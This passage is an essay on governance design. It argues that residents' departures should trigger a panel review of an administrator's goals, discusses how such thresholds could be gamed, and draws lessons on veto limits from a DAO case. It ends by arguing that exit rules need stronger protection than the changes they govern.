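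A right to leave doesn't change a government's goal unless somebody with authority responds. A law could require a panel of people to review a goal once enough residents had left because of it, and suspend any pending change in the meantime. Single departures, which achieve nothing alone, would then add up without leavers having to organise.

Lido's thresholds would be far too high for a country. Even in one of its worst years of emigration, Sweden lost only nearly 1 percent of its people. The law could instead compare departures with the usual rate, both overall and for particular groups, since a mass departure of chronically ill patients might barely change the total. It should count people rather than the tax they pay, or a few rich residents could force a review of any tax they disliked. Five people accounted for over half the Nouns tokens cashed in.

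An administrator could keep departures just below the number that triggers a review by making private offers to people preparing to leave, or by registering December's departures in January. A rival region could also trigger reviews by paying people to move. People who can't leave would never be counted, which is the largest gap. Sworn objections could count alongside departures, but they are a form of voice rather than exit.

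The panel would also need limits. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found 38 DAOs that allow someone to cancel members' proposals. In one of them, Venus, most of the votes backed a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the person with the veto cancelled it. The veto saved the money, but it also let one person overrule a majority. A review panel should be able to suspend a goal and send it back to parliament, but not choose a new one.

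The rules about leaving need the strongest protection. If the government had to give a year's notice before changing an administrator's goals but could abolish that requirement overnight, the requirement would not protect residents. Users of a blockchain rollup face the same problem if its operator can remove their ability to withdraw. Any change to the exit rules should therefore require longer notice than the changes those rules govern, and residents should be able to leave under the old terms until it takes effect.
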